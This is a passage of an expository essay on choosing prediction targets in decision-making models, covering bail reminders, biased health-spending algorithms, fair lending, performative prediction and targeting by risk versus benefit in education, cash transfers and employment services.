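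The resemblance weakens over a longer period. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research in which time in jail before trial increased later offending and reduced employment. A judge who detains someone because of a high score may therefore create amplifying feedback by raising that person's score at the next arrest.

The recorded outcome is also much broader than the one that worries judges. *Defining Flight Risk* points out that judges and lawyers speak of "flight risk", while statutes and risk-assessment tools define it as the risk of any failure to appear. A defendant who mixed up the date counts the same as one who fled the country, even though the first needs a reminder and a judge might reasonably detain the second.

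Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested reminders with 5,709 clients of the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They randomly chose about half to receive texts seven days, three days and one day before each hearing. At the first hearing, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of the clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. Over the whole experiment, 6.2% of clients without reminders and 4.8% of those with them were jailed for missing court. The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case.

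Earlier trials gave mixed results. In two of the five that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, reminders clearly reduced missed hearings, by 26% and 39%, but those trials covered only minor offences. In two others the reductions were smaller and could have been due to chance, and in the fifth the warrant rate was slightly higher with reminders. The Santa Clara trial included felony cases, which makes it more relevant to bail, but its result may not carry over to other counties.

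Once a court adopts reminders that work, its old records overstate the risk of missed hearings. In the Santa Clara trial, a model fitted to clients without reminders would predict a 12.1% risk for a group that misses 9.7% of hearings with reminders, which is about a quarter too high. Suppose a court detains anyone whose predicted risk is above 18%, and a model fitted to the old records predicts 20% for one defendant. If reminders lower everyone's odds by the same proportion as in the trial, her real risk is now about 16%, but the court still jails her. It then can't observe whether she would have attended her hearing if released, so her case can't help correct the model.

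Retraining would fix much of this if the court used only recent cases and recorded who got a reminder. The court would still have no recent outcomes for people like her unless judges released some of them. The average also hides differences between people, since a text reminder helps someone who forgot but probably does little for someone with no way to get to court.

### Spending in place of need

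A target can also be wrong without any feedback. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. They choose the patients using commercial algorithms of a type that scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

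The algorithm was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its target was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The predictions were fair when judged by spending but far from fair when judged by illness. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

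The two results fit together because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting time off work, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Any accurate forecast of spending would have reproduced this gap.

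Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working model has to predict. In a more realistic test, they trained three new models that had the same inputs and differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

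| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for somewhat less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Doctors had the final say over enrolment but hardly corrected the error caused by predicting spending. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

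The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined illness with spending, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues also checked whether the programme had improved the health of the patients it enrolled, because that would have made the high scores look wrong. They found no sign of a large effect, so feedback does not explain the gap. The remedy was to predict a different observed outcome, which anyone can check against medical records. The study therefore supports choosing the recorded quantity carefully, but gives little reason to abandon records altogether.

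### What a better proxy leaves in

Replacing spending with illness removes a measurement error, but illness also depends on past treatment. Suppose a patient would have three chronic conditions if he had always received good care. He received poor care and now has four, though his medical bills resemble those of someone with three. Measuring illness instead of spending raises his figure from three to four, but it can't show that he would have had three with good care.

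For the care programme, four is the right number, because he needs help with all four conditions whatever caused them. But suppose another hospital reserves a scarce treatment for the patients most likely to survive. Earlier doctors' neglect made him sicker, which lowers his chance of survival, so he loses this treatment because of the same history that gets him help from the care programme. Better measurement would not help him, since his lower chance of survival is real.

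A count of illnesses also has measurement error, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it is recorded. The Black patients in the study had more chronic conditions than the White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed as a result, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one.

### Two assumptions about the gap between groups

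*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes what a decision-maker wants to know about people, such as their ability, from what the decision-maker can observe, such as a test score. It describes two assumptions about how these are related, which lead to different interpretations of a gap between two groups' recorded outcomes. "What you see is what you get" means that the data show people essentially as they are, so the gap reflects a real difference. "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike in the quality that matters, so the gap comes from how that quality was measured.

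A college that admits students by test scores has to assume either that the scores reflect ability or that different groups of applicants are equally able. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American applicants. A college that trusts the scores should treat applicants with similar scores alike, while one that believes the groups are equally able should admit them at similar rates. Friedler and colleagues prove that each policy achieves its aim under its own assumption and argue that no single policy can do so under both.

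"We're all equal" can also be read to mean that the groups differ today for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of local schools. A college may then treat the groups as equal without believing that they are. The two readings share the same mathematics but have different consequences for choosing a target.

| Assumption | Meaning of a gap in recorded outcomes | Target that follows |
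|---|---|---|
| The data show people as they are | A real difference | The observed outcome |
| The groups are equal beneath the data | An error of measurement | The outcome after correcting the error |
| The groups differ, but through no fault of their own | A real difference that should not count | An outcome the decision-maker wants |

Data alone often can't settle which row applies. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, but police arrest one more readily for the same crimes. The true rate of reoffending usually can't be measured, so nobody can check whether a gap in arrests reflects a gap in reoffending.

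The truth may also lie between what the records show and equality between the groups. Suppose 20% of one group and 25% of another reoffend, but the records show 20% and 35%. Trusting the records triples the real gap, and assuming equality erases it. Both assumptions fail in the hospital data. Spending did not reflect how ill people were, and the groups were not equally ill, since Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average and White patients 1.2. About 12% of the patients were Black, so admitting both groups to the programme at equal rates would have lowered the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to about 12%, making the error worse. Measuring illness directly worked better than either assumption.

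Feedback can also make both assumptions true, each at a different time. In the earlier lending example, two groups with the same underlying risk ended up with different default rates because one was more sensitive to the price of credit. The recorded default rates are accurate, and the groups were equally risky before the lender's prices affected them. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who traces such disagreements to different views about when in a person's life society should equalize opportunity. If this lender uses today's records as its target, it charges one group more because of defaults that its own prices caused.

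## Three ways to aim at a desired outcome

A lender that doesn't want to charge people for defaults that its own prices caused needs a target other than today's records. A common suggestion is to target the desired outcome, but that phrase can refer to three quite different proposals.

The school that tutors pupils with a predicted dropout risk above 20% can illustrate the three ways. Tutoring cuts one group's dropout rate from 30% to 10%, but suppose the school wants it to be 5%.

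| Proposal | What the model reports | What the school does | Pupils who drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the output to match the wanted world | 5% | Gives no tutoring | 30% |
| Steer, by choosing the prediction for its effects | Any figure above 20% | Tutors the group | 10% |
| Predict counterfactually | 30% without tutoring, 10% with it | Tutors the group if the gain is worth the cost | 10% |

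Altering the output does worst here because the school helps pupils with high predicted risk, so it withholds help from those whose predictions are lowered. A bank that refuses people with high predicted risk would lend to them if their predictions were lowered. Nobody can tell whether an altered prediction will help people without knowing the decision rule.

### Which pictures to show for "CEO"

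Altering a model's output is easier to defend when people see the output itself and no threshold turns it into a decision. An image search engine, for example, shows users the pictures it predicts they will find relevant. *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release, reports that women were 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO", compared with 27% of American chief executives.

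*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) describes three options for a search engine. Its image results for an occupation can keep or exaggerate the gender stereotype, match the real workforce, or show men and women in roughly equal numbers. For chief executives, that would mean about 11%, 27% or 50% women. Kay and colleagues don't recommend any of the three, but they want designers to know that they are choosing one of them.

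The gap was smaller for most occupations. Across 45 occupations, a job in which half the workers were women would have had about 45% women in its results. *An Image of Society* (2021) put the figure at 42% and found little improvement since the earlier study. Developers of image generators face the same choice, and their generators' output differs widely. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), women appeared in 48.4% of Ideogram's pictures of gender-balanced occupations, but in only 3.2% of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

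Kay and colleagues tested whether the pictures change what people believe. They asked participants to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then two weeks later showed them search results with an altered mix of men and women and asked again. Each extra 10 percentage points of women in the results raised the estimates by about 0.7 points. At that rate, raising the share of women in the "CEO" results from 11% to 50% would increase people's estimates by less than 3 points. Participants already had a good idea of the real proportions, so they had little to learn from the pictures. They also gave higher ratings to results that fitted the stereotype, so a company that tuned its rankings to users' ratings would have a reason to keep the stereotype in its results.

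Pictures have much more influence when people know nothing about a job. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) used four occupations that few Americans have heard of, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a cutter of gems). The study's 130 participants saw mock search results with either 90% men or equal numbers of men and women. Beforehand, they tended to think a man was more likely to do each job. Afterwards, those who had seen balanced results named a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had seen mostly men.

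Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant based on photographs. They picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after balanced results. In a later experiment, 128 people also chose women more often after seeing results with 70% women than after seeing results with 90% men.

This is good evidence that search results can affect a choice between strangers for an unfamiliar job. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, where employers know the job, read applications and decide days or weeks after any search. Vlasceanu and Amodio also found, in samples of 37 and 52 countries, that searches for "person" returned a larger share of men where gender inequality was greater. They suggest a cycle in which inequality shapes search results, which shape decisions that preserve the inequality. They tested two links of that cycle separately, but nobody has yet traced the whole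 cycle to see whether biased hiring changes later search results.

A balanced page of pictures seems a reasonable choice for a search engine, since it makes some users' beliefs about the workforce only slightly less accurate. Someone planning how many women a profession needs to recruit should use employment statistics instead.

### A lending rule that lowers the scores of the people it favours

Altering an output is riskier when the resulting decision can harm the person. Suppose a regulator orders a bank to lend to the same share of people in each of two groups. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that this rule, known as demographic parity, can lower the average credit score of the group it is meant to help.

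In one simulation of lending, a borrower's credit score rises 75 points if she repays and falls 150 if she defaults, so a loan raises her expected score if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects a profit only if that chance is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse some people whom a loan would help, but everyone it accepts can expect their score to rise. Ordering the bank to lend more can lead it to accept people whose scores would be expected to fall.

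Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The majority group has 900 people, of whom 720 have a 95% chance of repaying and 180 have a 40% chance. The minority group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default.

Left alone, the bank lends to 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority. It could equalise the rates by refusing 540 good borrowers in the majority, but making 60 unprofitable loans to the minority costs much less. Of the 80 minority borrowers, 52 can be expected to repay and 28 to default. Those who repay gain a total of 3,900 points, while those who default lose 4,200.

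| Lending rule | Loans to the minority | Bank's expected profit | Average change in minority scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | $55,000 | +10.5 points |
| Equal lending rates | 80 | $48,000 | −3 points |
| Largest gain in minority scores | 40 | $54,000 | +12 points |

The harm depends partly on the minority being small. If the two groups were the same size, bad loans to the minority would cost the bank more, and it would do best by lending to 40% of each group. That would be ideal for the minority's scores, but the bank would refuse half of the majority's good borrowers.

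Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a score rises 75 points after a repayment and falls 150 after a default. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent less to everyone and equal lending rates no longer lowered that average. A milder rule, which equalises lending rates only among people who would repay, caused no fall in either case, though Liu and colleagues prove that it can in others.

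The result also assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant. In the example, a loan lowers the score of a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying by 37.5 points on average. If a refusal damaged her finances by the equivalent of 40 points, because she lost work without her van, she would be better off with the loan.

The bank may also underestimate the minority's chance of repaying. If the 60 people it rates at 50% really have a 70% chance, equal lending rates raise the group's average score by 15 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that underestimating a group widens the range of cases in which such rules help it.

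Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, shown in the last row of the table. The bank estimates how a loan would change each person's score, then chooses the lending policy that raises the minority's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, this costs the bank $1,000 instead of $7,000 and helps the minority far more. The goal of helping the group is now part of the decision rule instead of the output, and this works only if the estimates are accurate.

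### Choosing a prediction for its effects

An earlier section described operators who steer people so that the operators' predictions look accurate. Steering can also serve ends that most people would welcome. According to *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025), Miller and colleagues (2021) and Juan Perdomo (2023) proposed that if a prediction helps to bring about an outcome, we may as well judge the prediction by how good that outcome is.

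Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, express the difference with two loss functions. Let y be 1 if a pupil graduates and 0 if she drops out, and let ŷ be the predicted chance that she graduates. A model built to forecast tries to minimise

(ŷ − y)²,

while a model built to steer towards graduation tries to minimise

1 − y.

The steering loss doesn't contain ŷ, so it doesn't reward accurate predictions. At the school with the 20% threshold, a model could predict a 100% dropout risk for every pupil. All of them would get tutoring, and the model would do as well on this loss as one that predicted the true risks of the pupils who need tutoring.

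A model that reports a 100% risk for every pupil can't help a school with a limited number of tutors decide whom to tutor first, though a false number is hard to object to when it keeps pupils in school. A steering model whose loss included the cost of tutoring would exaggerate some pupils' risks and understate others', and a teacher reading the figures couldn't tell which risks were too high and which too low.

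### Zezulka and Genin's argument

Zezulka and Genin reject steering, and they also reject the attempt to make forecasts come true. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. When predictions decide who gets help, they change outcomes, so an accurate prediction may still be a bad guide to action.
2. Making predictions fit their own effects restores accuracy, but it can lock in bad outcomes.
3. Choosing predictions for their effects loses the trust of the people who use them, and it assumes that everyone has already agreed on the goal.
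4. Predictions of what would happen under each available action avoid both problems, and people who disagree about goals can all use them.
5. Modellers should therefore predict counterfactual outcomes and leave the goals to whoever makes the decision.

The pneumonia patients with asthma illustrate the second premise. Suppose again that 5% of them die with intensive care and 20% die if doctors send them home. Suppose also that the share doctors admit rises steadily with predicted risk, from nobody at 0% to everyone at 20%. If the forecast is 5%, doctors admit a quarter of them and about 16% die. If it is 20%, doctors admit them all and 5% die. The only forecast that comes true is about 11.4%, at which doctors admit 57% of them. A modeller who cared only about accuracy would choose that forecast, and about six more patients in every hundred would die than if doctors had admitted everyone.

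The hospital's records would then confirm the forecast every year. Some philosophers of science advise modellers to lean towards the less harmful error, which here means overestimating the risk. Zezulka and Genin reply that this advice covers only errors, and a forecast that makes itself true is not an error. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) make the related complaint that research on algorithmic fairness has studied bias and discrimination at length but largely neglected predictions that shape outcomes. They argue that such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use the predictions.

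For the third premise, Zezulka and Genin imagine an employment office in Graz, Austria, where caseworkers reserve the best training courses for jobseekers at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers want to narrow the gap between men and women, so they label more women as moderate-risk. At first, more women get training. Then the caseworkers notice that the scores have drifted from their usual levels and suspect that the model is understating risk. They start reserving places for people labelled low-risk, who are more often men, so the modellers' plan backfires.

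The story isn't evidence that caseworkers would react this way, but staff in real trials have ignored or overruled models they had less reason to distrust. Telling the caseworkers about the steering would be more honest, but then they could no longer read the scores as information about jobseekers.

The complaint about settled goals has less force in a hospital, where nobody wants asthmatic patients to die, than in an employment office, where one caseworker may want to help the people who are worst off and another may want to help those who will gain most. A model can openly recommend whom to train, but it has to build in one of these goals. Suppose a jobseeker called Wallace is on a list of the hundred neediest people but not on a list of the hundred who would gain most. Neither list shows whether training would transform his prospects or do nothing for him, so the caseworkers can't use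 the lists to settle their disagreement.

### What "high risk" leaves out

The fourth premise starts from an ambiguity in statements like "This man is at high risk of long-term unemployment", which could mean that he is at high risk whatever the office does, or that he is at high risk unless it helps him. A model fitted to past records estimates his risk if the office treats him as it has usually treated people like him, so it supports neither reading.

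In symbols, let Y¹ be the outcome if a person gets help and Y⁰ the outcome if he doesn't. D is 1 if he gets help and 0 if he doesn't. The observed outcome is

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D).

An ordinary forecast of Y mixes the two outcomes, Y⁰ and Y¹, in proportions set by past decisions, while a counterfactual prediction estimates each separately. The table gives invented figures for three groups of 100 jobseekers. Each rate is the share who become long-term unemployed.

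| Group | Rate without training | Rate with training | Share trained in the past | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 74% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 20% | 74% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 80% | 34% |

Groups A and B have the same recorded rates, although training helps A six times as much as B. If the office gives all 100 training places to A, 175 of the 300 people become long-term unemployed, compared with 185 if it gives them to C and 200 if it gives them to B. Group A also has the highest risk without training, so both caseworkers should choose it. Zezulka and Genin cite a similar finding from their simulations with Swiss records. The next section covers how often need and benefit coincide in practice.

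Sometimes the two goals do conflict. If group B's rates were 90% without training and 85% with it, B would be the neediest group but A would still gain more from training. Both caseworkers could then see that choosing B would leave 25 more people in long-term unemployment, and they could argue about whether helping the neediest group justified that. Zezulka and Genin call such predictions "discourse-supportive", because each side can work out how far a proposal would fall short by the other side's standards as well as its own.

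Kim and Perdomo show that one model can serve many goals. Their "performative omnipredictor" takes a person's features and a possible decision, and returns the probability of the outcome under that decision. A user with a given objective then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss for each person. For every objective on a list fixed in advance, the results are nearly as good as those of the best decision rule in a chosen set. The objectives can be opposites, such as making an outcome more common and making it rarer.

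The model also doesn't have to capture everything about how people respond. Its size depends on how complicated the objectives and rules are, how many decisions are possible and how much precision the user wants. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of objectives.

These guarantees hold only if the learning method has data in which decisions were made at random, so a school would have to assign tutoring by lottery. The decisions also must not alter the features that the model uses. The objectives score one person at a time, so an office with only 100 places to offer would have to represent the shortage as a penalty for each place it fills.

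### Objections to counterfactual prediction

Without a lottery, the predictions depend on assumptions that no one can fully check from the records. In group A, 50% of the 20 people who had training became long-term unemployed, compared with 80% of the other 80. Suppose caseworkers had chosen the 20 most motivated people for training, and 60% of them would have become long-term unemployed without it. Training then lowered their rate by 10 percentage points, but a comparison with the other 80 people suggests 30. The comparison is fair only if the records include everything that affected both the caseworkers' choices and the jobseekers' prospects.

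The records must also include both people who got the help and similar people who didn't. This overlap was missing at the school that tutored all its poor attenders and nobody else. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) applies this requirement to a new policy at an employment office. The policy must not create new options or send any group to a programme that the group has never attended.

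This is a problem for Zezulka and Genin's medical example. They say that modellers could have protected patients with asthma by reporting Y⁰, the risk if doctors sent them home. But if doctors had admitted nearly all of these patients, the records contained almost no cases from which to estimate Y⁰. A model could extrapolate from patients without asthma, but patients with asthma might respond quite differently. To report honestly, the modellers would have had to leave the estimate blank and warn that the risk was unknown. That would still have been safer than reporting the 5% from an ordinary forecast, because the doctors would have used their own judgement.

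Effects can also change when an organisation acts on predictions at a larger scale. If a course helps a jobseeker by moving her ahead of someone else for the same vacancy, it may cut her risk by 30 percentage points without reducing total unemployment. A small randomised trial would measure her gain correctly but could miss the other person's loss. Kim and Perdomo's model has the same limitation, because in it each person's outcome depends only on her own features and the decision about her. An office that plans to train ten times as many people can't simply multiply the predicted gains by ten.

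Zezulka and Genin also have to assume that reporting Y⁰ and Y¹ doesn't change either of them. They mention a doctor who becomes complacent after reading that a patient will do well in hospital, and a patient who overhears a bad prognosis and responds less well to treatment. They think such effects are usually small if the person who decides on the treatment doesn't give it, and if staff are careful about what they tell the patient. These conditions may fit an employment office that sends people to outside courses, but they fit a school less well, because a teacher may read a pupil's prediction and then teach that pupil for the rest of the year.

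The last objection is that counterfactual predictions are less neutral than they look, because somebody has to choose which actions to compare. An employment office might predict each jobseeker's prospects with and without a training course, but never with affordable childcare. A mother in group B, whose risk is 75% without the course and 70% with it, would then seem impossible to help. Zezulka and Genin accept that their method can cover only a few actions, mostly ones that organisations have already tried. The choice of outcome is also a value judgement, since an office that counts any job as a success may prefer a course that leads quickly to bad jobs.

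These judgements are at least easier to see than the ones in an ordinary forecast. A caseworker who reads "75% without training, 70% with it" can ask what would happen with childcare. If she sees only the recorded rate of 74%, she may not realise there is anything to ask.

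## Choosing people by risk or by expected benefit

Suppose an employment office has figures for every jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment with and without training, but can afford to train only half of them. It could give the places to the people at highest risk or to those whose risk would fall most with training. The table gives an invented example with four jobseekers and two places.

| Jobseeker | Risk without training | Risk with a computer course | Risk with a language course |
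|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Boris | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Clara | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| David | 30% | 10% | 25% |

Without training, an average of 2.5 of the four would become long-term unemployed. Ranking people by risk would pick Anna and Boris, who have the highest risk, for either course. If the office offers the computer course, training Anna and Boris lowers the average to 2.35, while training Clara and David lowers it to 2. If it offers the language course, Anna and Boris gain most, and training them lowers the average to 1.8.

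The people at highest risk may or may not benefit most from help. A course can lower a 10% risk by at most 10 percentage points, so people at very low risk are always poor candidates. People at high risk have more room to improve, but the course may not address their main obstacle.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's dropout warning system, which ran from 2012 to 2023, chose pupils by risk. Each year it scored middle-school pupils using more than 40 features and labelled about 11% of them high-risk, and the state advised schools to attend to those pupils first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils.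 The scores predicted on-time graduation with an AUC of 0.80.

The scores ranked pupils well overall, but they were too pessimistic, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35% for White pupils and nearly 60% for non-White pupils. A school working down the list would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

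Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just either side of the cut-off between the moderate-risk and high-risk labels. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. Five points would be a large effect, roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The result is therefore consistent with either a large benefit or no effect. The study also doesn't show whether pupils at the highest risk gained more or less than those near the cut-off.

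Randomised trials of other warning systems have been no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 schools that found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no change in suspensions or low grades. This may be because a warning doesn't specify what a school should do. Liu and colleagues note that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what the schools did.

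Schools may not have needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues built a model that used only facts about each pupil's school and district. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as riskiest, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used the pupils' own records. If help adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, using either list would raise the state's graduation rate by about half a point. The state could also help whole schools, for example by paying for smaller classes. Five of its 500 or so high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that working with schools or districts was "much more actionable".

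The drawback of the school-based list is that it easily misses struggling pupils in successful schools. The argument also rests on the assumption that help works equally well for the pupils on both lists. Those on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help, but nobody has tested this.

### Students who needed only a reminder

American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) reanalysed two randomised trials in which some students at New York City community colleges received extra texts and emails about renewing. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% among 25,167 students in 2017, and from 38% to 50% among 40,638 students in 2018.

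Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges could have reminded only half the students. The colleges had assigned reminders at random, so for any proposed rule, some students had by chance been treated as the rule would have required. They estimated each rule's results from those students, weighting them according to the probability of that assignment, much as the correction for uneven patrols weights crime records. They tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to fit it.

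| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects, as estimated by a flexible machine-learning method | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, as estimated by a simple model based on their chance of applying | 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need a reminder most was therefore worse than choosing at random. The simple model helps to explain why. It assumes that

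chance of applying = 1/(1 + e^(−α − βt)),

where α summarises the student's characteristics, t is 1 if she gets reminders and 0 if she doesn't, and β is the strength of the reminders. With a β that raises a 37% chance to 43%, a 5% chance rises only to about 6%, and a 90% chance to 92%. Reminders do most for students in the middle, who are already close to applying. Some of those least likely to apply had left college, and reminders had less effect on them.

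Prioritizing the students most likely to apply would also have worked fairly well, but nobody could have known that before the trial. Reminders are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they put anyone off, so a college could simply remind everyone. The choice of whom to prioritize matters more for scarce help such as tutoring, which may well work differently from a text message.

### Cash for the poorest, or for those who gain most

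Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a charity's randomly timed cash transfers to poor households in rural Kenya. From data on 4,749 eligible households, they predicted how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would add. They compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, though many households can belong to both.

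In these working-paper figures, the poorest half would have consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most. But the half that gained most had a 64% larger gain in consumption than the poorest half. Larger households and those headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain more, while households headed by the young or the old were more likely to be poor. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also gained more, perhaps because they had a use for money they had been unable to borrow.

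Adding up extra consumption ignores the fact that a dollar probably matters more to a poorer household. Economists allow for this by choosing the households that maximise

the sum of W(Y⁰ + TΔ),

where Y⁰ is a household's consumption without the transfer, Δ is its gain, and T is 1 if it gets the money and 0 if it doesn't. W rises more slowly as consumption increases. Suppose one household lives on $50 a month and would gain $10, while another lives on $80 and would gain $14. Counting dollars favours the second household. Counting percentage gains favours the first, by 20% to 17.5%.

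In Kenya, the differences in gains were large enough to still matter after this kind of adjustment. Over a conventional range of preferences, the best selection included at least as many of the households that gained most as of the poorest households. In the published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

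Estimates of who gains most depend heavily on the method. In the Kenyan data, ordinary regression picked households that were poorer but gained much less, because it overestimated their gains. In the student trial, by contrast, a simple model did better than a flexible one. An organisation can't tell in advance which method will work, so it needs to test the ranking on people whose data weren't used to build it.

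### Austria's middle group

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to concentrate its support on the middle of three groups of jobseekers. Its model put people in the top group if their predicted chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months was above 66%, and in the bottom group if their predicted chance of at least 180 days of such work within two years was below 25%. Everyone else went in the middle group. Advocates argued that expensive courses would make little difference to people with very good or very bad prospects.

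That is a claim about benefit, but the model predicted only risk. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, point out that nobody had made a substantive case for using risk to estimate benefit. They also criticise a feature called "obligation to care", which applied only to women and lowered their predicted prospects. Its defenders said that it reflected the "harsh reality" of who does the caring, but under the AMS's rule it could have moved women into the bottom group and denied them training.

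The AMS began developing the system in 2016, and its advisers were due to start using it on 1 January 2021, according to a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The data protection authority banned it in August 2020. A lower court overturned the ban, but the higher court set that ruling aside in December 2023 and asked for a fresh review. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency, reports that the lower court again decided in the AMS's favour on 1 September 2025, partly because advisers kept the final decision. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that they could also correct the model's figures.

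VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete all the system's data before it won the case, and that the project is over. Austria therefore never found out whether its middle group would have gained most.

### The same rule on Swiss records

The closest evidence comes from Zezulka and Genin's simulations using the records of 32,148 people who had registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They compared an Austrian-style rule with one that puts people at the highest risk first, modelled on practice in Flanders, Belgium. In one version of each simulation, people got whichever available programme was estimated to help them most, and in the other they got a programme at random. The actual rate of long-term unemployment was 41.4%.

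| How the office picks each person's programme | Highest risk first | Middle group first |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective programme available | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Random programme | 40.0% | 40.2% |

Putting the middle group first had no advantage, and it narrowed the gap between women and men slightly less than putting those at highest risk first did. With the best available programmes, the gap fell from its actual 3.9 percentage points to 3.2 when those at highest risk came first and to 3.4 when the middle group did.

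The order of the queue mattered much less than the choice of programme. Vocational and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, but together they had only 869 participants. Job-search programmes had 5,868 participants and seemed to raise the risk by about 3 points. When the simulation made every programme five times larger and matched people to the best one available, long-term unemployment fell to 34.6% under both rules.

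According to Zezulka and Genin's 2025 paper, the Swiss study found that high-risk workers stood to gain most from training but had been less likely to get into the most effective programmes. The figures for foreign nationals partly fit this pattern. About 52% of them became long-term unemployed, compared with 36% of Swiss citizens. Foreign nationals made up 36% of the sample but only 20% of those on computer courses. Women, however, held 61% of the computer places, although they too had a higher risk than men. Where the pattern does hold, a high risk score partly reflects earlier exclusion from good courses, and an office that withheld training because of the score would help to keep it high.

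The Swiss results are less certain than those from New York or Kenya, because caseworkers did not assign the programmes at random. But the records include the caseworkers' own assessments, so they are less likely to leave out something important. The figure for larger programmes is the least certain, since courses may work less well at that scale.

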